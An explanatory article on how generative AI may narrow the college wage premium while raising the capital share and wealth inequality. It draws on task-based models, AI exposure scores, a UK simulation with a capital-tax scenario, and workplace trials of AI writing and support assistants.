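# Generative AI, the pay premium for cognitive work, and the gap between workers and capital owners

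## Wage gaps and capital income

Generative AI produces text, computer code, images and other material, much of which resembles work that employers have long paid graduates to do. If it can draft a contract or find the error in a program, the skills behind graduates' higher pay become less scarce, and the pay gap between graduates and other workers may narrow. Some of the money that firms save on graduates reaches customers as lower prices and some may reach other workers, but some goes to the people who own the software, the computers it runs on and the firms that use it. Wages could therefore become more equal while the gap between people who live on wages and people who own assets grows.

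### Measures of the two gaps

The college wage premium is how much more graduates earn than workers without a degree. Economists usually give it in log points, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two groups' wages. A premium of 0.575 means that graduates earn about 78 percent more, because e raised to the power 0.575 is about 1.78. The premium can fall because graduates' pay drops or because other workers' pay rises, and the premium alone does not show which happened.

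The labour share is the part of income from production that goes to workers. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software, patents and land. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. If output grows by 20 percent and total pay by 10 percent, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of the income.

The return on capital is the yearly income from an asset as a percentage of its value, so a flat worth 200,000 that brings in 8,000 a year after costs returns 4 percent. In economics, rent is income above what was needed to bring an asset or service into use. Owners usually earn it because competitors cannot copy the asset or service. If a firm needs 11 million a year to cover the costs of an online service and satisfy its investors, but collects 15 million, the extra 4 million is rent.

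Wealth inequality is inequality in what people own minus what they owe. It differs from inequality in yearly income, but the two reinforce each other because wealth produces income and people with high incomes save more. The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of both, and runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).

### How tasks set wages

Much of the recent economics of automation starts from tasks instead of whole jobs. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews this approach and uses the smartphone as an example. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, keeping the accounts, and advertising and shipping the phone. Firms assign each task to the type of worker or capital (equipment and software) that can do it most cheaply.

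Two inputs are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. In the task model, a worker and a program are perfect substitutes within a single task. Different tasks are closer to complements, just as a phone needs a battery however good its camera is. When software makes one task cheap, a larger share of spending goes to the other tasks.

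From these assumptions Acemoglu and colleagues derive the wage of any group of workers:

w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) × A^(1 − 1/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

Here y is total output, ℓ is the number of workers in the group, and A is their general productivity. λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. Γ is the group's task share, roughly the share of the economy's work, weighted by value, that the group does.

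Automation takes tasks away from the group, which lowers Γ. This is called displacement. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises y and the demand for every task that people still do. Since the wage depends on y multiplied by Γ, a group that loses a tenth of its task share needs output to grow by about 11 percent to keep its old pay. A group that loses no tasks benefits from the extra output. If graduates are the ones losing tasks, the college wage premium falls.

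Two complications to this simple case matter for graduates. First, displaced workers compete for other people's tasks, which spreads some of the harm to other groups. Lawyers who lose legal research to software and move into office administration would push down pay there too. Second, software that only makes workers more productive can still lower their wage when λ is below 1, because the exponent on A is then negative. If each analyst can do the work of two and clients want no more analysis than before, analysts may earn less even though software has taken over none of their tasks.

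The model's prediction is clearer for the division of income between labour and capital. When software takes over a task from workers, the payment for that task goes to capital, so automation always lowers the labour share, even when wages rise. New tasks in which people have the advantage can offset this. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in an earlier article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour. Past examples of such tasks include computer-assisted design and new kinds of programming and customer service.

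The basic model treats capital as a good that firms produce at constant cost and use up in the same period. The capital share is therefore a production cost and does not make anyone richer. For a lower labour share to make capital owners richer, the model would need to include either durable assets with a higher return or rents from products that competitors cannot copy.

There is fairly strong evidence that displacement affects relative pay. Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 percent. A 10 percent gain in new tasks was associated with an 8.5 percent relative rise in pay. Together, lost and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent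 of the changes in pay between groups. The estimates don't show whether a group became poorer in absolute terms, because comparing groups leaves out the gains that automation brought to everyone.

### Computers and routine work

In those decades, the groups that lost out were mostly less educated. A conventional computer program follows explicit instructions, so it could take over work that could be written down as rules, including much clerical and factory work. Demand shifted towards experts who made decisions that rules didn't cover. The US college wage premium rose from 1980 to about 2015 (Katz 2025, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*). In the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) write that earlier waves of automation raised wage and wealth inequality together.

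Computers were only part of the cause. Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, treats the premium as the outcome of a race between technology, which raises demand for graduates, and education, which supplies them. Average schooling grew by nearly 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 for those born between 1951 and 1993. Comparing the period after 1980 with 1939 to 1979, he attributes three quarters of the shift to the supply of graduates growing more slowly and one quarter to demand growing faster.

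Acemoglu and colleagues list Canada, Japan, Britain and Sweden among the countries where the premium rose, but it stayed level in France and Italy and fell in Korea, the Netherlands and Spain. They suspect that European wage-setting institutions, such as high minimum wages, held pay gaps down.

The premium had also stopped growing well before generative AI could have affected it. Katz finds it flat from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared. One explanation, from *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, is that new technologies need skilled people at first but become standard equipment for everyone else as they age, and that the arrival of new technologies slowed in the 2000s. So the drop from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, reported in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), began after the premium had already stopped growing.

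A smaller premium would also leave much wage inequality in place. Rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the increase in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. Growing inequality among graduates, including the rise of the top 1 percent, was the other large component over the whole period.

### Which jobs generative AI reaches

Generative AI learns what to do from examples, so it can write an email or analyse data without anyone spelling out the rules. It should therefore be able to do more well-paid office work than earlier software could. Most of the evidence for this comes from exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

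The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), written by a team mainly at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 each judged whether a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task gets 1 if a chatbot alone would do that, 0.5 if it would require further software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called beta, is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

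For example, an occupation with four core tasks, one scoring 1, two scoring 0.5 and one scoring 0, has a beta of 0.5. Its beta would be 0.25 if the raters had given no credit for software that does not exist yet, and 0.75 if they had given full credit.

Higher-paid occupations generally had higher exposure scores. At the lowest of five job preparation levels, no workers were in occupations with a beta above one half. The share was 34.5 percent at the second-highest level but only 26.45 percent at the highest.

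Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, took a different approach and also found that occupations' exposure to language modelling rose with pay. They used survey answers to rate how closely each of 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and inductive reasoning, relates to language modelling. An occupation's exposure score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how common and how important each ability is in the job. Telemarketers scored highest, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history.

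Software might give a telemarketer good answers during a call, or it might make the call itself. Felten and colleagues point out that the telemarketer's exposure score is the same in both cases. Their measure deliberately doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, but the effect on the wage premium depends almost entirely on which happens.

The scores may also not be very specific to AI. The language-modelling scores correlate at 0.979 with an older version by the same researchers that also covered video games, image recognition and other applications. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that both this family of scores and the GPT-4 ratings largely measure how cognitive a job is. If so, slower wage growth found in exposed jobs may be due to something else that affected desk work in the same years, such as the spread of remote working.

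Exposure ratings also don't measure actual use. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the 2023 ratings with records of what people used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, while recorded Claude use covered 33 percent. People also use other companies' models, so the second figure understates total use. The most exposed quarter of workers by this usage-based measure earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure.

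The numbers also depend heavily on who or what does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three recent AI models apply the standard test to the same tasks, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. When they used the ratings to estimate effects on county labour markets, the result ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on the rater. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, add that the 2023 scores reflect an early-2023 model and American job descriptions, and that a list of separate tasks misses judgement, trust and whatever connects one task to the next. Eloundou and colleagues themselves conceded that most of their analysis fails if jobs do not really break down into tasks.

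Uncertainty in the exposure scores probably does little to weaken the claim that generative AI reaches higher-paid work. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the scores with seven newer models, using news and research reports as evidence and checking the results against actual use of Claude. The number of US workers in highly exposed occupations ranges from 8.6 million to 45 million, depending on how much weight is given to software that nobody has built. But the exposure gap between the best-paid and worst-paid workers hardly changes. Average exposure is 0.418 for the best-paid fifth and 0.086 for the worst-paid fifth, a gap of 0.33, compared with 0.32 in the 2023 ratings.

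*The OECD AI exposure measure* poses a more serious challenge. It compares what AI systems can do with what each occupation requires, across nine areas of ability. By that measure, AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that call for complex decisions and responsibility. Many people in administrative jobs have no degree. If firms automate in that order, generative AI might at first raise the premium, as computers did, before lowering it.

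Rockall and colleagues think AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing high earners, who are highly exposed to it. But they note that these workers' tasks also appear highly complementary with AI, which may make them more productive. High earners are also better placed to gain from higher returns on capital.

### An example with ten workers

In a hypothetical economy, four graduates earn 10 each and six other workers earn 5 each, so wages total 70. Capital earns 30. After firms adopt AI, graduates' pay falls to 8, other workers' pay rises to 5.5, and capital earns 45. The pay gap between the two groups of workers narrows, but total wages fall to 65 even though total income rises from 100 to 110.

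Graduates now earn 1.45 times as much as other workers, down from 2.0 times. Wages make up 65 out of a total income of 110, so the labour share has fallen from 70 to 59 percent. Both parts of the argument hold, but whether incomes as a whole are more equal depends on who receives the capital income, which has not yet been assigned to anyone.

Suppose the four graduates own all the capital in equal parts. Each used to receive 10 in wages and 7.5 from capital, for a total of 17.5, or 3.5 times the other workers' 5. Each now receives 8 in wages and 11.25 from capital, for a total of 19.25, which is still 3.5 times the other workers' 5.5. The rise in capital income has exactly offset the narrower wage gap. If capital had earned 50 instead of 45, with the same wages, the ratio would have risen to 3.7.

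| Who owns the capital | Graduates' average income relative to other workers', before and after | Gini coefficient of total income, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten workers equally | 1.6, then 1.25 | 0.12, then 0.05 |
| The four graduates equally | 3.5, then 3.5 | 0.30, then 0.30 |
| One graduate | 3.5, then 3.5 | 0.39, then 0.42 |

Wages and output are the same in every row, so whether total income inequality falls, stays the same or rises depends on who owns the capital. The average graduate's income is the same in the last two rows, but in the last row three of the four graduates have only their wages, which have fallen by a fifth, while the fourth receives 53 of the economy's total income of 110.

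## A UK simulation with both effects

In the ten-worker economy, the effect of AI on total incomes depended on who owned the capital. Rockall and colleagues study the same question using British data. Their simulation combines a survey of workers' jobs, pay and savings with a model in which AI takes over tasks and raises the return on capital. In the main scenario, wages become more equal, but wealth becomes much less equal.

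### Exposure and assets by income

The data come from the Wealth and Assets Survey, which covers the income and assets of a representative sample of UK households. Rockall and colleagues use the waves from April 2016 to March 2020, which end before the pandemic could distort the data. Their sample has 28,588 working-age employees from 14,780 households. They leave out self-employed people because their income mixes pay with profit.

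They rank occupations by Felten and colleagues' older AI exposure index, from 2021. The highest-ranked occupations that together account for 30 percent of all hours worked count as exposed. For comparison, they repeat the exercise with an index of routine work, the kind that earlier software and machines took over. The two waves of technology are therefore equally large by construction and differ only in which workers they reach.

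About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of total income are in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. Routine work has the opposite pattern, with nearly half of the lowest-income workers in exposed jobs, compared with fewer than a fifth of the highest-income workers. Members of the same household also tend to have similar exposure, so pooling their incomes gives couples little protection.

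High-income workers own most of the wealth and get a larger share of their income from sources other than wages. They also hold a larger share of their wealth in what Rockall and colleagues class as risky assets: shares, corporate bonds and defined-contribution pensions, whose value depends on how investments perform. The safe assets are homes and other property, cash, government bonds and defined-benefit pensions, which pay a fixed amount. The survey counts dividends and rent but not gains on unsold shares, so it understates the capital income of the highest earners.

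High earners may also be at less risk from AI than the 60 percent exposure figure suggests. Rockall and colleagues use a second index, from earlier IMF work, that measures how likely AI is to assist workers instead of replacing them, given the social and physical setting of their jobs. This complementarity index also rises with income up to about the 80th percentile, then levels off. The survey alone therefore can't show whether high earners will lose or gain from AI.

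### From lost tasks to wages

The model divides the workforce into 100 groups, one for each percentile of the income distribution, and gives each group its own set of tasks. The wage of a group is

w = (1 − α)(η/l)Y

Y is the economy's total output. η is the share of all spending that goes to this group's tasks, whether people or machines perform them, and l is the number of workers in the group, so (η/l)Y is the spending on these tasks per worker. α is the share of that spending that goes to capital for work done by machines or software, and the workers receive the remaining 1 − α. The equation is the task model's wage formula with λ = 1 and (1 − α)η as the group's task share.

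Suppose AI raises α from 0.35 to 0.45 for one group while output grows by 10.6 percent, as in the main scenario. The group now keeps 55 percent of the spending on its tasks instead of 65 percent. Its new wage is 0.55/0.65 × 1.106 = 0.936 times the old one, a fall of about 6.4 percent. A group whose α stays the same gets the full 10.6 percent rise. For a group that starts at 0.35, the wage stays the same if α rises by about 0.06.

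The simulation compares income percentiles, and the equation has no term for university degrees. A fall in simulated wage inequality therefore implies a lower college wage premium only to the extent that graduates fill the upper percentiles.

Nobody knows how much AI will raise α, so Rockall and colleagues borrow a number from the past. They assume that AI will raise the capital share of the whole economy by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as it rose in Britain between 1980 and 2014. They then spread this increase over the 100 groups according to exposure:

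1/(1 − α_z,new) − 1/(1 − α_z,old) = ω_z × [1/(1 − α_new) − 1/(1 − α_old)]

The subscript z marks a group, terms without it refer to the whole economy, and ω is the group's exposure relative to the average. The model's parameters imply a British capital share of about 42 percent in 2014, which would rise to about 47 percent. A group that starts with a 42 percent capital share and has twice the average exposure would end with a share near 52 percent and lose 8.5 percent of its pay. If it had half the average exposure, its pay would rise by about 5 percent.

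### Why the return on capital rises

Firms that hand tasks to AI need more capital. In the textbook growth model, households finance it by saving more whenever the return on capital rises, until the return falls back to its old level. Economists call this a perfectly elastic supply of capital. Automation then increases the amount of capital without permanently raising its return, and in the long run the whole productivity gain goes to workers.

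Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built the model that Rockall and colleagues adapt, and their main departure from the textbook is that fortunes don't last. Each year a household has a probability p of losing all its wealth. This is a crude stand-in for failed businesses, heirs who spend their inheritance and young people who start with nothing. Because some fortunes are always disappearing, other households must keep building new ones, and they will save that fast only if the return stays high enough. In the simplest version of the model the long-run return is

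r = ρ + pσα_net

Here ρ is the discount rate, the return at which a household neither adds to its wealth nor runs it down. σ measures how reluctant people are to give up consumption now for more later, and α_net is the capital share after subtracting depreciation.

The formula comes from setting saving equal to loss. A household that keeps its fortune increases its wealth, including the value of its future wages, by (r − ρ)/σ a year. For the economy's capital to stay constant, this saving has to replace the fraction p that disappears each year. The larger capital is relative to wages, the more there is to replace, and the higher the return has to be. With the values both papers use, p = 4.5 percent and σ = 2, a 10-point rise in the net capital share raises the return by 0.9 points. If p were zero, the return would stay at ρ regardless of automation.

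An increase of less than one percentage point sounds minor, but it can absorb everything that workers would have gained. Moll and colleagues show that the productivity gain from automation must be divided as follows:

productivity gain = (1 − α) × wage growth + α × growth in the cost of capital

The cost of capital is the return plus depreciation, about 11.5 percent a year in the US calibration. Suppose productivity rises by 2.5 percent and α is 0.345. If the cost of capital is fixed, wages grow by 2.5/0.655, or 3.8 percent. If it rises by a tenth, or roughly one percentage point, capital owners receive 0.345 × 10 = 3.45 percent, more than the entire productivity gain, so wages have to fall by about 1.5 percent.

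In their full numerical example, automation raises the US capital share from 34.5 to 43 percent, matching its actual rise between 1980 and 2014. The return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. Output ends 11 percent higher and mean wages 1 percent lower. With a perfectly elastic supply of capital, the same automation would have raised mean wages in the long run.

The higher return also concentrates ownership, because households that avoid losing their fortunes build them up faster. Moll and colleagues find that this concentration matters far more than the shift of income towards people who already own capital. If ownership had stayed as it was in 1980, a one-point rise in the net capital share would have added only 0.07 points to the income share of the richest 1 percent of Americans. The ten-worker economy leaves out this concentration because its ownership never changes.

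Rockall and colleagues use the extended version of the model, which has two kinds of assets. Only some households, 10 percent in the British calibration, can invest in risky business capital. The others can hold only safe bonds, whose return barely rises with automation. In Moll and colleagues' model, households in every wage group are equally likely to be investors, so the growing wealth gap is mainly between successful investors and everyone else, rather than between high and low earners. A well-paid professional who loses tasks to AI and owns no business capital would be worse off.

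Some evidence suggests that returns have behaved as the model predicts. The return on US business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020, even though the return on safe assets fell. But this doesn't show that automation was the cause. Moll and colleagues point out that higher markups (the margin of prices over costs) or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on returns and on wealth at the top.

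### Results for AI and for routine automation

The main AI scenario treats exposure as displacement, so AI replaces people at a share of their tasks and doesn't otherwise help them. The wage Gini falls by 1.73 points, where a point is 0.01, and the wealth Gini rises by 7.18 points. Wages fall for high-income workers and rise for low-income workers. Total income still grows for people at the very top, because their capital income rises by more than their wages fall.

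| Scenario | Wage Gini, points | Wealth Gini, points | Capital share, points | Output | Mean wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine automation, 1980 to 2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces exposed workers | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also complements some workers | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| The same, with higher overall productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
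| AI replaces exposed workers and firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

Mean wages hardly change in the main scenario because output rises by roughly a tenth while the labour share falls by roughly a tenth, from about 58 to 53 percent.

Routine automation raised both kinds of inequality in the model. It took tasks mainly from low earners, so their wages fell most, and capital owners gained as they do with AI. The mechanism and the assumed rise in the capital share are the same for AI and routine automation, so whether wage inequality rises or falls depends entirely on which workers are exposed.

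The wealth result hardly depends on which earners lose their tasks. It is 6.89 points when low earners do and 7.18 when high earners do. It depends instead on how much income moves from labour to capital, which Rockall and colleagues set themselves in both scenarios.

Rockall and colleagues checked the wage predictions for routine automation against what happened to British pay between 1980 and 2014. The model fits fairly well except for the lowest-paid workers, whose wages held up better than predicted. They think the National Minimum Wage is part of the reason. The check gives some support to the wage equation, but it does not test whether AI exposure leads to displacement in the way that routine work did.

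When Rockall and colleagues allow for complementarity, the wage Gini falls by only 0.22 points, about an eighth as much as in the main scenario. They model complementarity as an increase in η, which shifts spending towards occupations in which AI assists people. Workers in those occupations still lose tasks, but the tasks they keep are worth more. In the earlier example, a 7 percent increase in η would cancel the exposed group's 6.4 percent wage loss. Since the values of η must add up to 1, the shares of other groups, mostly low earners, have to fall.

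In this version, complementarity can raise one group's share of spending only by lowering another's, which may be too pessimistic about low earners. Rockall and colleagues therefore add a variant in which AI also raises productivity more generally. Mean wages then rise by 1.6 percent and all groups are better off than before AI, but neither Gini coefficient changes.

### Why expensive workers attract more automation

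So far, firms in the model automate every task that AI can do. In practice, adopting AI costs money, and the savings depend on the wage a firm would otherwise pay. If software can do an hour's work for £30, a firm has reason to replace an analyst who costs £60 an hour but not a clerk who costs £15.

Rockall and colleagues build this choice into an extended model in which tasks differ in complexity, q. A person needs the same time for a task whatever its complexity, but the capital required rises with q to the power λ, which they set at 3. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the task model's wage formula.) Machines are cheaper up to the threshold

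q* = ((w/ψ)/R)^(1/λ)

where w/ψ is the cost of doing the task with labour, ψ being the worker's productivity, and R is the cost of capital. If one group's labour costs eight times as much as another's, firms automate its tasks up to twice the complexity.

A firm can then pay to adopt AI, which reduces the capital that a task requires. Adoption is worthwhile for tasks of intermediate complexity, and the range of these tasks is wider where wages are high. Older machines already do simple tasks cheaply, and people remain cheaper for the most complex tasks even with AI. Adoption also makes the threshold more sensitive to wages by raising the exponent from 1/λ to (1 + β)/λ, where β is the benefit of adoption in an occupation and is proportional to the occupation's exposure. Because high earners are expensive to employ and work in exposed occupations, firms automate much more of their work.

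With this choice, the capital share rises by 10.2 points instead of 5.5. The wage Gini falls by 3.91 points and the wealth Gini rises by 13.67, both changes roughly twice as large as in the main scenario. Output grows by 20.7 percent, but mean wages fall by 0.5 percent. Low-income workers gain more and high-income workers lose more than in the main scenario.

Most of the extra output comes from using more capital. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by only 1.7 percent. This is partly because Rockall and colleagues assume, based on studies of industrial robots, that automating a task cuts its cost by about 30 percent. In their sensitivity tests, larger savings raise everyone's wages but leave wage inequality unchanged.

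The same choice makes almost no difference to the results for routine automation, where the Ginis rise by 2.16 and 6.92 points. This is partly because Rockall and colleagues tuned the extended model to reproduce the historical rise in the capital share. For AI, the 10.2 points are a prediction that depends on another borrowed number, the 80 percent fall in the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots in Britain between 1980 and 2014. The researchers assume that the cost of adopting AI will fall by the same percentage by 2048.

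AI hardware has become cheaper much faster than that. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. By that estimate 80 percent looks cautious, but chips are only part of what a firm pays for, and the cost of reorganising its work around AI may fall much more slowly.

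None of the published scenarios includes both complementarity and the choice of adoption. Both affect high earners most, but they push wage inequality in opposite directions, so −3.91 points is better read as the result for an AI that only replaces people.

### A 15 percent tax on capital

Rockall and colleagues simulate one response to a widening wealth gap: a 15 percent tax on capital income that pays for an equal grant to every household. Under AI, the tax would raise revenue equal to 5.6 percent of the economy's output before the tax was introduced.

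The wealth Gini is 3.74 points lower with the tax than in the same economy without it. The tax also discourages AI adoption in well-paid occupations, which protects high earners and raises the wage Gini by 0.70 points. But when the grant is counted with wages, inequality falls by 3.44 points, and the lowest-income households are better off.

In the simulation, the tax lowers output by 26.9 percent and mean wages by 11.8 percent. For routine automation, the losses are 15.5 and 8.7 percent, so Rockall and colleagues conclude that redistribution costs nearly twice as much with AI. If AI had first raised output by 20.7 percent, the tax would leave the economy 12 percent smaller than before AI arrived.

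Two assumptions explain part of the loss. The tax applies to all capital, including buildings and ordinary machinery, so it also affects firms that don't use AI. Output also depends heavily on the amount of capital, because AI has already raised the capital share to about 52 percent in this scenario.

A third reason is that the model appears to count some of the tax's damage twice. In the paper's appendix, firms pay (1 + τ)R for capital, where τ is the tax rate, and households' return is multiplied by 1 − τ. The productivity of the whole economy is also multiplied by (1 + τ)^(−α), where α is now the economy's capital share. A uniform tax makes firms use less capital and can deter adoption, but the model already records those losses in the amount of capital and in α. There is no obvious reason for the tax to make the remaining capital less productive as well.

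In a rough calculation with a capital share of 52 percent and an unchanged pre-tax return, a 15 percent higher cost of capital cuts long-run output by about 14 percent. The productivity term cuts it by about as much again, for a total loss of 26 percent, close to the reported figure. For routine automation, the same calculation gives a loss of 18 percent, compared with the reported 15.5 percent.

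The reported wages also suggest that the tax lowers output by less than 26.9 percent. Total wages in the model equal (1 − α)Y, and this identity reproduces the mean wages in every scenario in the table to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't fit the tax results. The capital share falls by just 1.6 points, so a 26.9 percent drop in output should lower mean wages by about 24 percent, twice the reported 11.8 percent. A wage loss of 11.8 percent would fit a fall in output of about 15 percent, which would leave the economy about 3 percent larger than before AI. That fall in output would still be large for a 15 percent tax, and larger than the roughly 10 percent that the reported wages imply for routine automation.

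A tax on AI capital alone appears to reduce output much less. Luduvice and Pinheiro simulate a 92 percent tax on income from AI capital after depreciation, the rate that raises the most revenue in their model of the US economy. Output falls by only 1.8 percent, although the stock of AI capital shrinks by 63 percent. But AI is still a small part of all capital in their data, so the tax raises little revenue, lifting government grants from 2.9 to 3.4 percent of the average worker's income. If AI capital became as important as it is in the British simulation, both the revenue and the loss of output would be larger.

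Governments could also try to tax rent but not the ordinary return on investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend this for assets that nobody can reproduce, such as land, spectrum rights and unique datasets. Taxing the rent from these assets wouldn't discourage investment the way the 15 percent tax does. Rockall and colleagues can't test the idea with their model, because its firms compete perfectly and earn no rent.

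According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), a fixed tax on AI designed for a world in which AI mostly replaces workers causes large losses if AI mostly complements them, and vice versa. The paper instead proposes a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise.

### The assumptions behind the result

The simulated rise in wealth inequality is only as reliable as the model's 5.5-point input. Taking that number from history assumes that automation caused the whole increase in the capital share between 1980 and 2014. Moll and colleagues make the same assumption for the United States, though they acknowledge that markups and other forces played a part. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which builds on their model, cites research by the economist Matthew Rognlie showing that much of the measured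 rise came from housing and markups. If automation caused only half of the British increase, repeating its effect would justify an input of less than 3 points, and the effects on wages and wealth would both be smaller.

The simulation is also a poor guide to how much of the 7-point rise in the wealth Gini would have happened by 2048. It compares two long-run states of the economy, before and after AI. Moll and colleagues concede that fortunes take a long time to build up in models of this type, so top inequality changes much more slowly than in the actual data.

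The model's most restrictive assumption for wages is that nobody can change occupation. Workers lose tasks but never their jobs, and they stay in the same group on lower pay. If professionals who lose tasks could move into less exposed work, the wage gap would narrow less. It would narrow more if workers could move in the other direction. In the model of Althoff and Reichardt (2026), AI lowers the skill that some tasks require and lets less skilled workers into jobs that used to be closed to them.

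The model also leaves out the creation of new tasks. Rockall and colleagues give social media managers and app developers as examples of jobs that nobody predicted before the internet, and they accept that their estimates may understate what workers gain. New tasks would raise the labour share and so reduce the increase in wealth inequality. Their effect on the wage gap would depend on who was qualified to do them.

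The exposure index predates ChatGPT, but it matches the later language-modelling scores so closely that updating it would not change the ranking of occupations much. A bigger weakness is that it gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although AI may replace one accountant and make another more productive.

The wage result depends more on whether AI replaces or assists exposed workers than on any of this, as the change from −1.73 to −0.22 points shows. Luduvice and Pinheiro find some evidence that it assists them. In their estimates for the US economy, AI capital weakly complements skilled workers and their equipment, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 (values below 1 indicate complements). Halving the price of AI in their model makes pay slightly less equal, raising high-skill workers' wages from 1.82 to 1.85 times those of low-skill workers.

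Their model can also produce the opposite result, with the ratio falling to 1.73 if AI's weight in production doubles from its present level and its price stays the same. The estimate comes from years in which that weight was only about 2.4 percent. In the model, AI works only alongside skilled labour, which rules out AI taking over clerical work or helping less skilled people do more. The estimate weakens the case for assuming that exposed high earners will simply lose their tasks, but it can't establish how AI will affect them once firms use it as widely as the British simulation assumes.

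## Workplace trials of AI assistance

The wage result of the British simulation depends mainly on whether AI replaces well-paid workers or assists them. Researchers can test part of this in trials that give some people an AI tool, withhold it from others and compare their work. In the best-known early trials, weaker workers gained more than stronger ones, as one would expect if AI makes skill less scarce. Later trials have had more mixed results, and most measure output rather than earnings.

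### Customer support and professional writing

The largest of the early studies covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. Most of the agents work in the Philippines, and they answer technical questions from small American firms by chat. In autumn 2020 the company began giving them an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

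Managers decided who got the assistant and when, except in a small randomised pilot. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, therefore compared the change in output among agents who got the assistant with the change among agents who didn't have it yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2 to 2.3. The weakest fifth of agents, judged by their earlier performance, solved 36 percent more. The strongest fifth solved about as many as before, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

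The likely reason is that the software's makers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. Weaker agents therefore received suggestions modelled on their best colleagues' replies, while the best agents received suggestions based on methods they already used. Newcomers also improved faster with the assistant, performing as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

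For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang ran a randomised online experiment in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, managers and grant writers. Each participant wrote two short pieces of the kind their job requires, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second piece. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

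ChatGPT cut the average writing time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. People with a low grade on the first of two pieces gained one to two points on a seven-point scale and finished about ten minutes sooner. People with a high first grade saved about as much time, but their grades did not improve. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so the first grade did little to predict the second when people used ChatGPT.

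One reason is that the writers contributed little. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited the text typically spent only a few minutes on it, and their versions scored no higher than ChatGPT's unedited text.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to the gains current systems would produce.

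### Adding to output and multiplying it

A larger percentage gain for weaker workers doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps them more in absolute terms. Suppose one worker produces 4 units a day and another produces 10. AI could change their output in several ways:

| Effect of AI | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 6 |
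| Adds 5 units to each | 9 | 15 | 1.67 | 6 |
| Multiplies each output by 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Produces 9 units alone, replacing any worker who produces less | 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 1 |

If AI adds 5 units to the output of a worker who produces 4 and of one who produces 10, the weaker worker gains 125 percent and the stronger one 50 percent. The ratio of their outputs falls, but the difference is still 6 units. If AI instead raises both workers' output by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same and the difference grows.

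The writing experiment looks most like the last row. ChatGPT supplied text of a certain quality, and people whose own writing was worse moved up to that level. If AI could produce 12 units alone, the two workers would be equal, but an employer would have little reason to pay either for their skill. Output can therefore become more equal because AI helps weaker workers or because workers' own ability has stopped mattering. Researchers often can't tell from the trials which has happened.

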